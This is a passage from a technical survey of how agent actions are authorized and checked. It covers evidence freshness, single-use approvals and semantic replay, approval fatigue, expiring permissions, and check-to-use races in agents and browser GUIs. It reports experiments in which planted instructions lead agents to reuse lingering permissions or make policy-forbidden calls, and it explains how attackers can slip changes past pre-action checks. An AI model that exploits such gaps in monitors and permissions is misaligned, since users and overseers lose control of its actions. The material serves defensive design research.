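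Nonces avoid the need for matching clocks, and current attestation technology commonly uses them, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026). However, the issuer must answer at the moment of the check. If the check runs at 10:20, a test service can sign a new number then, but a release owner who is away can't.

A nonce also dates only the signature. If the test service ran the tests at 10:00 and signs the stored result at 10:20 with the verifier's number, the signature is seconds old and the result is twenty minutes old. RFC 9334 handles this by having the issuer report how long it held the result before signing. The verifier then requires

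(time of check − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of the test) < threshold.

If the verifier sends the nonce at 10:20:00 and checks the answer at 10:20:04, and the test service reports a delay of 20 minutes, the total is 20 minutes and 4 seconds. The verifier measures the 4 seconds on its own clock and the test service measures the 20 minutes on its clock, so the two clocks don't have to agree, but the verifier has to trust the reported delay.

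Epoch identifiers suit a verifier that deals with many issuers, because it stores a few recent identifiers instead of one number per request. However, they show age less precisely, because identifiers take time to arrive and the verifier usually has to accept the previous one as well. If a new identifier goes out every five minutes, a result can be almost ten minutes old and still pass.

An attacker who can forge epoch identifiers can keep every participant in the same epoch, which RFC 9334 compares to freezing time. Authenticating the messages that carry the identifiers prevents forgery, and a transport that detects gaps reveals missing identifiers. An attacker can still delay the identifiers, so a verifier might accept old evidence from a device that someone has since taken over.

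With all three methods, something can change just after the issuer signs. RFC 9334 accepts this and aims only to make the evidence recent enough for the party relying on it.

### An upper limit on age

How should a verifier allow for clock error? Li and Wang (2026), in *TWS-V*, give a cautious rule. They work on agents that act on images, for instance by clicking a button that they found in a screenshot a few seconds earlier. Their software checks the evidence for each action just before the agent carries it out, and it treats every time as an interval. If the observation took place between o⁻ and o⁺, and the action will take place between d⁻ and d⁺, the greatest possible age of the evidence is

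A_max = d⁺ − o⁻,

the latest possible time of the action minus the earliest possible time of the observation.

Suppose the test service read the version of the production database at 10:00 by a clock that may be two minutes fast or slow, so the true time was between 9:58 and 10:02. The release service plans to publish at 10:20 by a clock that may be wrong by one minute, and its queue can add up to three minutes, so it will publish between 10:19 and 10:24. The evidence could therefore be up to 26 minutes old at publication (10:24 − 9:58), although the two clock times are only 20 minutes apart. If the release owner accepts evidence up to 25 minutes old, a verifier that uses the greatest possible age will block the release, but one that only subtracts the clock times will allow it.

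Li and Wang add two conditions on order. First, the observation must certainly come before the action (o⁺ ≤ d⁻), which holds here because 10:02 is before 10:19. Second, any check the action depends on must certainly have finished by the time of the action. If the same unreliable clock recorded the tests ending at 10:18, they may really have ended at 10:20. The release service might publish at 10:19, so it cannot yet rely on that result. When all these conditions hold and the intervals contain the true times, the observation's real age must lie between zero and the limit.

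If nobody knows how the two clocks relate, the observation's age has no upper limit. A program can easily hide this by treating a missing clock difference as zero, which again gives 20 minutes. Li and Wang's software never does this. It can return "unknown" as well as "eligible" or "invalid", and it withholds the action when the result is "unknown".

Li and Wang tested this on six movement plans from a robot model, replaying each under four conditions. The software admitted all six plans when their evidence was fresh and correctly bound. It blocked all twelve replays in which the evidence was too old or belonged to a different plan, and withheld all six in which the time of the action was missing. Li and Wang planted these faults themselves, so the result confirms that the software follows its rules but does not measure how often such faults occur.

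A release service can use a nonce to estimate how far a test service's clock is from its own. Suppose the release service sends the nonce at 10:20:00 and receives the signed answer at 10:20:10, and the test service has stamped the answer 10:23:05. The test service applied that stamp during those ten seconds, so its clock is between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 5 seconds ahead. The release service can then use those limits to calculate the evidence's age. This works only if the test service is honest.

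### Counting changes instead of minutes

Someone still has to set an age limit for evidence, and the right limit depends on how fast the subject changes. Li and Wang started with boxes drawn correctly around objects in three video clips and checked 120 cases to see whether the boxes still fitted later. All of them fitted after one frame, but 7 no longer fitted after five frames, 29 after ten, and 52 after twenty. In one of the three clips, every box still fitted after twenty frames, so an age limit strict enough for the other two would exclude good evidence from that one.

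A verifier can instead check whether anything has changed since the observation. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) introduces EvidenceNet, a system that does this for AI agents that configure computer networks. Each agent controls one router and can't see whether traffic gets through the whole network. EvidenceNet queries the routers after the agents make their changes and decides whether the job is complete. It keeps a counter that goes up by one with every successful configuration command, and labels each observation with the current count. When the count goes up, all earlier observations become stale.

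For the release, a counter like this would make the 10:00 test result stale as soon as the engineer upgraded the database at 10:15, and would keep it valid through a weekend with no changes. But EvidenceNet counts only commands that pass through its own interface, so it misses changes made any other way. It also discards every observation after any change, even an unrelated one. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking what each observation depends on, but this requires knowing all the indirect effects of a change, and they have not tested it.

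Researchers tested whether EvidenceNet refuses evidence that looks satisfactory but comes from the wrong router, belongs to a different record or is out of date. They took one successful run from each of three network tasks and replayed it three times under each of five conditions, which gave nine cases per condition. A content-only judge read what the observations contained but not where or when EvidenceNet had collected them. The alternative to this judge was a set of fixed checks on origin, freshness and content.

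| Evidence | State of the network | Accepted by the content-only judge | Accepted by the fixed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and current | working | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | working | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A substituted record | working | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault | failing | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | failing | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The content-only judge accepted all 27 cases with wrong-source, substituted or stale evidence, and the fixed checks rejected all 27. The network was failing only in the nine stale cases. In the other eighteen, the judge reached the right conclusion about the network from evidence that did not support it. The checks were written to catch these problems, and the cases come from only three runs, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere. The judge would fail the same way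 on other systems, however, because an observation from before a network fault looks exactly like one from a healthy network.

Signs of age in the text may not help a language model much either. Zhang and colleagues took six sound collections of observations and made four altered copies of each. One copy contained a visibly outdated snapshot, another contained an observation that a later one contradicted, and the other two misstated where the output had come from. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 altered copies in each of three trials. A simple program written for these four defects rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound collections. Neither model is among the strongest available now, and a better one might do well. But if a designer can state a freshness rule exactly, there is little reason to have a model apply it.

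### When recent evidence is not enough

Evidence can pass an age check and still fail to support the action. In one of Li and Wang's early tests, 111 of 200 planned clicks had become wrong by the time the agent was ready to make them. An age check alone caught none of these, presumably because all the observations were recent. Comparing the old and new pixels around the target caught 101 of them.

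Collecting newer evidence does not always solve the problem. In another test, Li and Wang's software detected that the evidence no longer supported an agent's planned click and requested a new location. The researchers had deliberately shifted the first new location away from the target. When the agent accepted that location because it was new, it completed 6 of 24 tasks and changed the wrong checkbox in the other 18. When the software also checked the new location, the agent completed all 24.

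This second check can also reject good replacements. In one simulated scene, the researchers moved a banana about ten centimeters while a robot was reaching for it. The robot's new plan was sound, since two other versions of the system carried it out successfully. But Li and Wang's checker rejected the plan based on an outside camera view, and the robot ran out of time.

Sometimes no check on the available evidence can establish whether an action is still correct. Li and Wang built a small web page where an agent has to click a certain symbol. After the agent finds the symbol but before it clicks, an identical copy appears below. In the "clone" version, the original stays in place and the planned click is still right. In the "swap" version, the original and the copy trade places, which makes the same click wrong. The screenshots from the two versions are byte-for-byte identical, both before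 and after the change.

Let p be the probability that a checker allows the click after seeing these screenshots. The checker receives the same input in both versions, so p must be the same in both. In the swap version, allowing the click is the mistake, and the rate of wrong actions is p. In the clone version, refusing is the mistake, and the rate of lost completions is 1 − p. Therefore

rate of wrong actions + rate of lost completions = p + (1 − p) = 1.

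A threshold on the pixels makes p either 0 or 1. Moving the threshold can trade one kind of error for the other but can't reduce their sum. A larger model given the same pixels can't reduce it either.

Li and Wang ran 20 episodes of each version with several checkers. In a separate set of 20 pairs, they tested two small neural networks trained to recognize invalid clicks. These networks classified the clicks but did not carry them out.

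| Checker | Right clicks allowed (clone) | Wrong clicks allowed (swap) | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the click if the pixels around it still match | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 |
| Always look for the symbol again | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 |
| Look again at random, 40% of the time | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 1.2 |
| Each of the two trained networks | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1.0 |

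The agent that always looked again found two identical symbols and declined to choose. The rule applies to probabilities, and with just 20 episodes per version, the random checker's sum is above 1 only by chance.

These two versions were part of a larger test with 180 episodes per checker. Matching pixels led to 119 completed tasks and 20 wrong actions, while always looking again led to 99 completed tasks and no wrong actions. The clone and swap episodes account for the whole difference. Which checker is better depends on how much harm a wrong click can do. Twenty more completed tasks may justify twenty wrong actions in a drawing program, but are unlikely to in a payment system.

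To reduce both errors, the verifier needs an observation that differs between the two versions. On the web page, this could be the identity of the code that runs when somebody clicks the symbol. In the release, the agent could likewise rerun the tests on commit A at 10:19 and get a result one minute old, but if the test environment still uses the old database, the result will be the same whether or not the engineer has upgraded production. To detect the upgrade, the release service has to read the version of the production database itself.

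## How often and how long one approval may be used

Even if the release service reads the production database's version itself and confirms that the approval for commit A is genuine, recent and still correct, it may be about to release A for the second time. Designers usually guard against this with a single-use number or token, like the one in the quiz approval. This only limits how often each token can be used, and an agent may be able to get a second token for the same approval.

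### One approval, two tokens

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, trace the problem through a bank transfer:

1. A user confirms one transfer of $500, and the issuer creates a single-use token, z₁.
2. The agent presents z₁. The transfer succeeds, but the reply never reaches the agent.
3. The agent cannot tell whether the money moved, so it requests the same transfer again.
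4. The issuer knows only that somebody has used z₁, so it creates a fresh token, z₂.
5. The payment service has never seen z₂ before, so it sends another $500.

A user agreed to one transfer but paid for two, even though each token worked only once. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, which occurs when a system issues, admits or carries out an authorization more times than its budget allows without any token working twice. The budget is the number of times the user agreed to the action.

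Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run included an uncertain outcome, so these figures don't measure how often such outcomes occur. Asking again is often sensible because the first action may have failed, so a safeguard has to make the second request harmless.

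### Counting uses of the approval

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps its count in a durable database called the ledger. Each approval has one record there:

α = (σ, e, b).

- σ identifies the action: the user, the operation, all its arguments, and the account or other resource it affects.
- e identifies the confirmation event, the one occasion on which the user said yes.
- b is the budget, which is 1 for the transfer.

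CapLease stores the agent, the session and the task separately from σ, as limits on who may use the approval and where. If σ included them, an agent that restarted in a new session would appear to be requesting a new action.

The confirmation event distinguishes a retry from a second payment. If the user wants to send $500 to the same account twice, σ is the same both times, but the second confirmation has a new e and its own budget. This works only if each confirmation always keeps the same identifier. If a phone sent one confirmation twice under different identifiers, CapLease would count two approvals.

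Each use within the budget passes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The ledger looks for a record with the same σ and e. If it finds one, it returns that record instead of creating another, so the agent's second request for the $500 brings no new budget.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the call, the ledger moves the use from issued to prepared in one indivisible step. If two copies of the agent try at the same moment, only one succeeds. The ledger also computes a key, k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool), where H is a digest function, ν is the record's identifier and j is the number of the use.
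3. **Committed.** The payment service makes the transfer and returns a receipt containing k, and the ledger marks the use as finished.

The value k is an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment service recognize a repeated request and return the earlier result instead of paying again. When a reply goes missing, the use stays in the prepared state, and CapLease sends the same request with the same k. A helper agent draws on the budget of the agent that delegated the job and has no budget of its own.

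Together, these rules are meant to guarantee that

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ budget.

Issues are the uses that the ledger makes available, admissions are those that reach the prepared state, and effects are the transfers that happen. The ledger alone can enforce the limits on issues and admissions, but the remaining limit, effects ≤ admissions, depends on the sink. If the payment service ignores the key, CapLease can admit one transfer, lose the reply, send the request again and cause a second payment. The ledger can't prevent this because it and the payment service are separate systems that generally can't update in one indivisible step.

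Xu and colleagues tested this by killing and restarting the software in 12,000 schedules that covered twelve points of failure. No action happened twice when the sink recognized the key, but when it did not, crashes between the effect and its receipt produced duplicates.

"Binding Verification Evidence to the Action It Authorizes" also presents Server Ledger, a plainer version of CapLease that keeps the same records on a server and gives the agent only a reference to them. Neither version exceeded a budget in tests of repeated requests, simultaneous use, crashes and replayed confirmations across the 282 actions. The protection therefore comes from the stored count, and a more elaborate token adds none. By contrast, a published scheme that ties each single-use grant to one exact operation blocked every reuse of a grant but allowed every new grant for the same approval.

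An accurate count of an approval's uses depends on the software recognizing repeated actions. Xu and colleagues wrote 324 pairs of calls that differed in form but had the same effect. A general method treated 13.9% of the pairs as different actions. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%, without merging any of another 324 pairs whose effects differed. Somebody has to write those rules and label each tool correctly. When the researchers mislabeled tools with side effects as read-only, unsafe actions got through in 9,302 of 9,584 security tests.

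### When a use counts as spent

A system could count a use of an approval when the call starts or only when it succeeds. After a timeout nobody knows whether the call succeeded, so counting only successes is unreliable, though it seems fairer to the user. The permission language *Agenra*, the policy checker LeanGuard and CapLease all count the use before the tool runs. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls the record of that use a dispatch reservation.

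| System | What it records before the call | After a lost reply |
|---|---|---|
| CapLease | the use is prepared | it sends the same request again with the same key |
| Agenra | the permit and one unit of quota are gone | both stay spent, even if the tool failed |
| LeanGuard | a dispatch reservation | the reservation stays, with any quota it used, and nothing retries automatically |

CapLease's approach can finish an interrupted job without involving the user again, but it is safe only if the sink recognizes keys. LeanGuard's approach avoids the second payment with any sink, but a transfer that really failed remains incomplete until someone investigates. LeanGuard's approach is better for an email service that ignores keys.

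LeanGuard also ties each confirmation to the exact action, the details the user saw and the state of the underlying data, and accepts each confirmation only once. Sankar and colleagues tested the whole system on simulated customer-service tasks with five small and medium-sized Qwen models. The agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade when LeanGuard was absent, and none when it was present. The policy covers much more than repeated use, so the result doesn't show how much the reservations alone contributed. Another model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced confirmations it should not have.

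Agenra checks both a permit for one exact call and a quota on how many such calls the task may make. In one sample application, an agent may send a report once. With a quota of one, the agent could not send it again, even with a fresh permit from a reviewer. Raising the quota to two kept every earlier workflow working but let the agent send the report again with a fresh permit. Raising a quota to allow retries may therefore also change what the user agreed to.

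Widening a permission that has a quota can block legitimate work as well as allow forbidden actions. Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once, and the software searches its permissions in order: one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A first uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer delete B. It can instead delete a file called A a second time, which the task didn't allow. *Agenra*'s software checks such changes before they go live. It certified all 21 of the sample changes that kept every workflow and none of the 30 that lost one, though the researchers wrote these samples themselves.

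Agents also repeat requests after a refusal, and the wording of the refusal affects how often. When LeanGuard reported only that a call had not run, the five models made 983 blocked calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they made 719. Xu and colleagues also found that more informative refusals helped in 100 tasks under attack. Agents safely completed 9 tasks after a bare refusal, 37 after a refusal with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to plan again. The message refusing a repeated request should therefore include the fact that the approval has already been used.

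### Why people stop approving each use

Limiting how many times an approval can be used protects the user only if someone considers each request before approving it, and a coding agent may make hundreds of requests in a day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee said that approving each step defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another found reading every request exhausting.

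Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. These percentages are rough because they are self-reported and the researchers recruited partly through their contacts and social media. People probably underestimate how careless they have become.

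This is the main argument for standing approvals, which cover future actions that match a rule. If people no longer have to approve routine test runs, they may have more attention left for a deployment. The survey suggests where such rules would be acceptable. Of the respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files. However, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and want to decide each time.

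Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. By this advice, a harness should not stop asking about `npm test` just because somebody has approved it forty times. It can still offer a rule after many identical approvals, provided the person makes a separate decision about the rule itself.

Rules that people write in advance do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' rules blocked less overreach than approval of each action or review by a model did. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent acted, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach they were asked about. So a standing approval can save attention, but the person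 has to be willing to commit to a rule and able to judge it.

### How wide a rule is and where it lives

The button that creates a standing approval usually says something like "always allow", which leaves open what it allows and for how long. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists three common widths. For a developer who has just approved a test run, they would work like this:

| Width | Saved rule | What passes later without a prompt |
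|---|---|---|
| Exact command | `npm test` | the same text, whatever the project's test script contains by then |
| Prefix | `npm test *` | the same command with any options or file names added |
| Whole tool | any shell command | anything the shell can do, including deleting the project |

A narrower rule means more prompts, because changing a single character of the command triggers a new request. Even approving the exact command does not guarantee the same effect each time, because colleagues can rewrite the script it runs, and a standing rule gives them months rather than minutes to do so.

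Joshi also describes three places to keep a rule. A rule in session memory is lost at a restart. Colleagues can share a rule in a project file, but they may also be able to change it. The safest place is a file that only the user can write. Joshi requires that the agent be unable to write to any of these places in any mode, since it could otherwise approve its own actions, perhaps by following instructions on a web page. Joshi tested this in a harness called Crewroom by trying to change the file with the agent's own tools, and every attempt failed. The catalogue draws mainly on that one harness, which Joshi built, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence about other products.

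Claude Code keeps different approvals for different lengths of time. According to Anthropic's documentation from mid-2026, a user who approves `npm test` can choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: `npm test *`", which covers more than the command on the screen. Claude Code saves this rule in a settings file at the root of the repository and applies it to future sessions anywhere in that repository, including sessions in additional working copies. Anthropic describes the saved approval for a shell command as permanent for that project directory and command, whereas approval to edit files ends with the session. Users who remember to check can see their rules with the command `/permissions`.

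Approvals given at two similar prompts can therefore last for very different times, one for an afternoon and the other for several years. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* also lists settings that an organization manages for its users and settings that a user sets on the command line for one session. The saved shell rules are in a file in the repository the agent works in, so their safety depends on the harness stopping the agent from editing that file.

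Long-lasting rules matter most when nobody is watching, because a scheduled job may start at night, read a web page with planted instructions, and then act under a rule that somebody saved for daytime use. In Joshi's design, an unwatched run cannot add rules, and it immediately refuses anything that would need a prompt unless a rule already allows it. Joshi warns that some harnesses mark a whole conversation as watched after one message from a person, so work that continues hours later still counts as watched.

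### Ending a permission with the job that needed it

An approval could instead last exactly as long as the reason for it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that gives coding agents temporary permissions and cancels them when a part of the task is finished. A written contract for each task specifies what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never do, and what ends each permission.

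In the paper's main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

1. At the start, the agent can work on the first file and its test, and can run that test.
2. The agent tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. The agent requests access to the second file. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO creates temporary handles, which are references that let the agent read and edit that file.
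4. The agent makes the change through the handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options that the agent sees.
6. The agent tries an old handle. PORTICO refuses, although the file's name is still in the agent's conversation.

The agent cannot end or extend the permission by making a statement such as "subgoal complete". The test result does affect the permission, because PORTICO itself started the test. To open the second file again, the agent needs a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of a new workflow phase.

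Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never canceled them. In ten runs, both versions completed every task without any out-of-bounds actions. When the agent later tried to reread a file whose permission had ended, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six scripted tests with an old permission to write, PORTICO allowed no forbidden writes and the other version allowed six. These results follow almost directly from the design, so a further test with a live model is more informative about agents. The model used a permission properly once and then received a planted instruction to use it again. Where the permission was still open, the model's reuse took effect in all six cases, which included file changes, changes to the repository's history or settings, and network requests.

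Ending permissions also means agents complete fewer tasks. On coding tasks that needed extra access, agents succeeded in 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed actions. Agents went out of bounds in about 8% of runs under the fixed list and in none under PORTICO. On real Python projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs under PORTICO and all 42 under a version that never canceled permissions. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave no way to reopen it, and some agents did not ask again. In a separate set of fourteen tasks on real projects, even agents with full access did nothing forbidden. Much of the time, then, PORTICO keeps some work from being completed in order to prevent misuse that wouldn't have happened. That tradeoff is easier to justify for network access or payments than for rereading a source file.

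Canceling a permission is harder when agents pass permissions on to one another. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that two systems can have identical permissions now but need opposite decisions after the same cancellation, because in one of them a helper also holds an independent grant. The software therefore has to record which grants support each permission.

### When the agent itself has changed

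An approval rule that lasts for months may still be in force after the agent it was granted to has changed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who lets a coding agent investigate a failing test. During the session, the agent saves untrusted tool output as a rule for itself, replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network, and hands the next phase to a helper that publishes releases. The approval is still in force, but the user never assessed the agent that now holds it.

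Zhang and Zhang would have the user fix two things when granting the approval. The effect ceiling, B, is the set of everything the agent may ever do under it. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the approval survives. At any moment the agent's active permissions are

P = P_proposed ∩ B,

so a proposal to do more than B allows has no effect. Permissions can shrink at any time. They can grow within B, but only under conditions that the approval states.

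The envelope and the ceiling are separate limits. Suppose the release owner approves future releases of one service to production, with an envelope that lets the agent save new notes but not switch to another company's model. If somebody makes that switch, the approval stops applying before the next release, even though releasing the service is still within the ceiling. The owner then decides whether to approve releases by the agent with the new model.

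Six kinds of change call for a fresh look:

| Change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | the agent saves a new rule for itself | reassess the agent, and continue only if the envelope includes this kind of change |
| Tools | somebody turns on network access | work out the permissions again, then narrow them or request a new approval |
| Delegation | a helper takes over part of the job | give the helper narrower permissions for that part only |
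| Phase of the task | the work moves from testing to deployment | require an explicit step before the new phase |
| Source of instructions | text from a web page ends up in memory | keep track of its origin, and review it before high-impact actions |
| Safeguards | somebody disables the sandbox or the logs | stop, and allow such changes only from outside the agent |

Software that compares an agent's model, tools and memory can miss a move from testing to deployment, because all three can stay the same even though the agent's next action will reach customers. Using a digest of the agent's entire state would catch every change to the agent, but it would also end the approval whenever the agent saved a harmless note. For an agent that keeps notes, this would bring back the constant prompts that standing approvals are supposed to avoid.

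After 200 releases without a problem, the owner might want the harness to extend the approval to other services automatically. Zhang and Zhang would let a good record unlock more of what the user already approved, but never raise the ceiling. Only a new approval from the user can change B. The agent often produces the record itself, through its own tests and logs, and would benefit from wider permissions. A good record on ordinary work also doesn't show that the agent would resist a planted instruction.

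Zhang and Zhang prove that no action can exceed the ceiling if an independent monitor sees every protected action, helpers never receive more than the user approved, and each request accounts for everything the action will do. The commit hook in Wang's experiment would violate the last condition because it added a file that was not in the approved command. Zhang and Zhang have not yet tested their design, so nobody knows how often it would suspend an approval over a harmless change. The user must also choose the ceiling, and a higher one means fewer prompts but less protection.

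## Checking authority at the moment the action takes effect

Suppose a release service confirms at 10:20 that an agent is under its ceiling, is using its approval for the first time and has a fresh test result. If the release owner withdraws the approval a tenth of a second later, and the service publishes a tenth of a second after that, the release goes out without permission. Checking closer to the release makes this rarer, but can't prevent it while the check and the release are separate steps. Researchers described the same fault in operating systems in the 1970s, and the remedies for files also apply to agents.

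### The file race and its two remedies

MITRE's example of a race between check and use was a privileged program that checks one file and then opens another under the same name. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) shows how this happens on Unix. The program calls `access` with the file's name to check whether the user has permission, then calls `open` with the same name. The system looks up the name separately for each call.

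A program is at risk when it leaves an interval between checking a name and using it, and someone untrusted can change what the name refers to during that interval. Bishop and Dilger ran a simple analyzer on the mail program sendmail and found 24 suspicious intervals. Five were real, and one of them could let a user read other people's confidential files.

One remedy is to hold a stable reference. When a program opens a file, the system returns a descriptor that refers to the file itself, so nobody can redirect it by changing the name. The sendmail fix changed permissions through the descriptor instead of looking up the name again. For a release, the stable reference is the commit's digest, because a branch name can later point to a different commit.

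The other remedy is to check and act in one atomic step, meaning that nothing else can happen in between. For example, a program can give up its extra rights and open the file as the user, so that the system checks permission and opens the file in the same call.

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that extra checks can't replace these remedies. Suppose a program checks a name any number of times, but no check returns a stable reference. A fast enough attacker can put the permitted file in place just before each check and swap the forbidden file back in just after it. The program finds no inconsistency because all its checks run on the permitted file, while its other calls run on the forbidden one. The argument applies to anything a program cannot check and acquire in a single step.

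Dean and Hu still hoped to make the attack impractical by checking and opening the file repeatedly, so that an attacker would have to win many races in a row. They estimated that seven extra rounds would reduce the chance of success to below 10⁻¹⁵. A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated this defense in more than 90% of trials on each of three operating systems. Dean and Hu had assumed that each race was hard to win, but an attacker can make it easier by slowing the program down.

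### Agents that check in one call and act in the next

Agents usually check with one tool call and act with another. Model inference runs between the two calls, and what the agent checked can change before it acts. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in agents, and it uses a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench. Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks, and kept the 66 user tasks that need at least two tool calls. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task and labeled the task vulnerable if an earlier call reads something that a later call needs to be unchanged. They labeled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

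By this rule, reading a calendar and then booking a free hour counts as vulnerable even if nobody else ever edits the calendar. The 56 tasks therefore show how common the pattern is in everyday work, but not how often it causes harm.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defenses, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
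- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o had picked out from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the plans that the agent produced. A tool's description does not reveal what the user wants from it, so the monitor lacked information that the human labelers had.
- Fusing two tools into one, so that both calls run without the model thinking in between, had the largest effect. With all three defenses in place, the average gap between check and use fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

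The combination also reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks that is a difference of about three, which could easily be chance. The evidence for the shorter gap is stronger, but a fused tool still makes two calls, and another process can act between them unless the service prevents it. Fusing also prevents the model from changing course after reading the first result.

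### Web pages that change before the click

For an agent that works through a screen, *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes the model's reading of a screenshot as the check and the mouse click as the use. In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on DynWeb, a benchmark with nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. The purpose-built pages change on a fixed schedule while the agent is deciding what to do.

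| What changes | Example | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the button that the agent is about to click | 5 | Seven agents failed every case and three failed none |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, and the user's limit is $600 | 7 | All ten agents failed every case |
| Validity | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 2 | All ten agents failed every case |

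The three agents that coped with layout changes identify a button by its place in the page's code. The other seven click at a position on the screen, so they hit whatever is there at the moment of the click. A button's place in the code is a stable reference, like a file descriptor, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails harmlessly. But it doesn't help when the "Buy" button is still the right one and the price beside it has changed.

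Some tests are strict. Two of the real-site tasks asked for the current price of Apple's stock or of Bitcoin, and an agent failed if the price had changed by the time it answered. Those prices update every few seconds and agents often take longer than that to answer, so failure was nearly certain but not very harmful.

Jiang and colleagues' defense adds a check just before the click. From the moment the agent looks at the page, software in the browser records every element that appears, disappears, or changes its text or size. If the record is empty when the agent is ready to click, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the click and alerts the user. The researchers ran one of the ten agents ten times on each of the 14 cases. Every case produced at least one failure without the defense and none with it, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. An instruction warning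 the agent about page changes made no measurable difference.

About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. Suppose the agent's thinking time varies evenly between a and b seconds, and the remaining window lasts w seconds. An attacker who changes the page at a single well-chosen moment then succeeds with probability

w / (b − a) = 0.13 / (15 − 10) ≈ 2.6%.

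In practice the rate was lower. The change fell inside the window twice in 1,000 trials with the page changing at a fixed time, and three times in another 1,000 with random times. The risk on a single visit is therefore small, but a site that receives a million visits from agents could still expect a few thousand successes. Borisov and colleagues' result is also a reason to expect attackers to improve on the measured rate.

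The defense also stops clicks when an advertisement refreshes or a harmless widget updates. The test counted only wrong actions, so it did not measure how many tasks these interruptions left unfinished. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser feature that would perform a click only if a condition submitted with it still holds, such as an unchanged digest of the button and its details. This would make the check and the click a single atomic step, but current browsers don't have the feature.

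### Five kinds of evidence for one action

Databases and release services, unlike web pages, can usually check a condition and write in one step, so their designers have to decide which condition to check.

Software often checks whether the item about to change is still the version that was approved. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, had one agent session queue a file change for approval while another session saved a newer version of the file. Nobody had revoked the approval, so the software wrote the old change over the new version. After the researchers tied each write to the file's approved version, the software blocked all 160 conflicting writes in a controlled test, but a version check can't detect a withdrawn approval.

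Commit-time authorization, Santos-Grueiro's proposal, therefore distinguishes five kinds of evidence. For the release of commit A, they could be:

| Evidence | What the sink has to establish | For the release |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A permission is in force and names exactly this action | The owner's approval of A for production stands |
| Premise | The outside facts behind the permission still hold | Production runs the database version that the tests used |
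| Dependency | Everything that had to come first has finished | The security review is complete |
| Binding | The request matches the action that the permission covers | The request publishes A to production and does nothing more |
| Eligibility | This route to the action is still open | Nobody has canceled the agent's run or replaced it with another |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and it adds the other three where they matter. The agent supplies none of this evidence. The approval service signs a claim that the approval is in force, the service that owns the database signs one about the database's version, and the software that coordinates the agents signs one about whether this run may continue. The agent carries only identifiers, which the sink uses to fetch the right claims.

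A set of claims offered for one action is a justification, J. It is valid if

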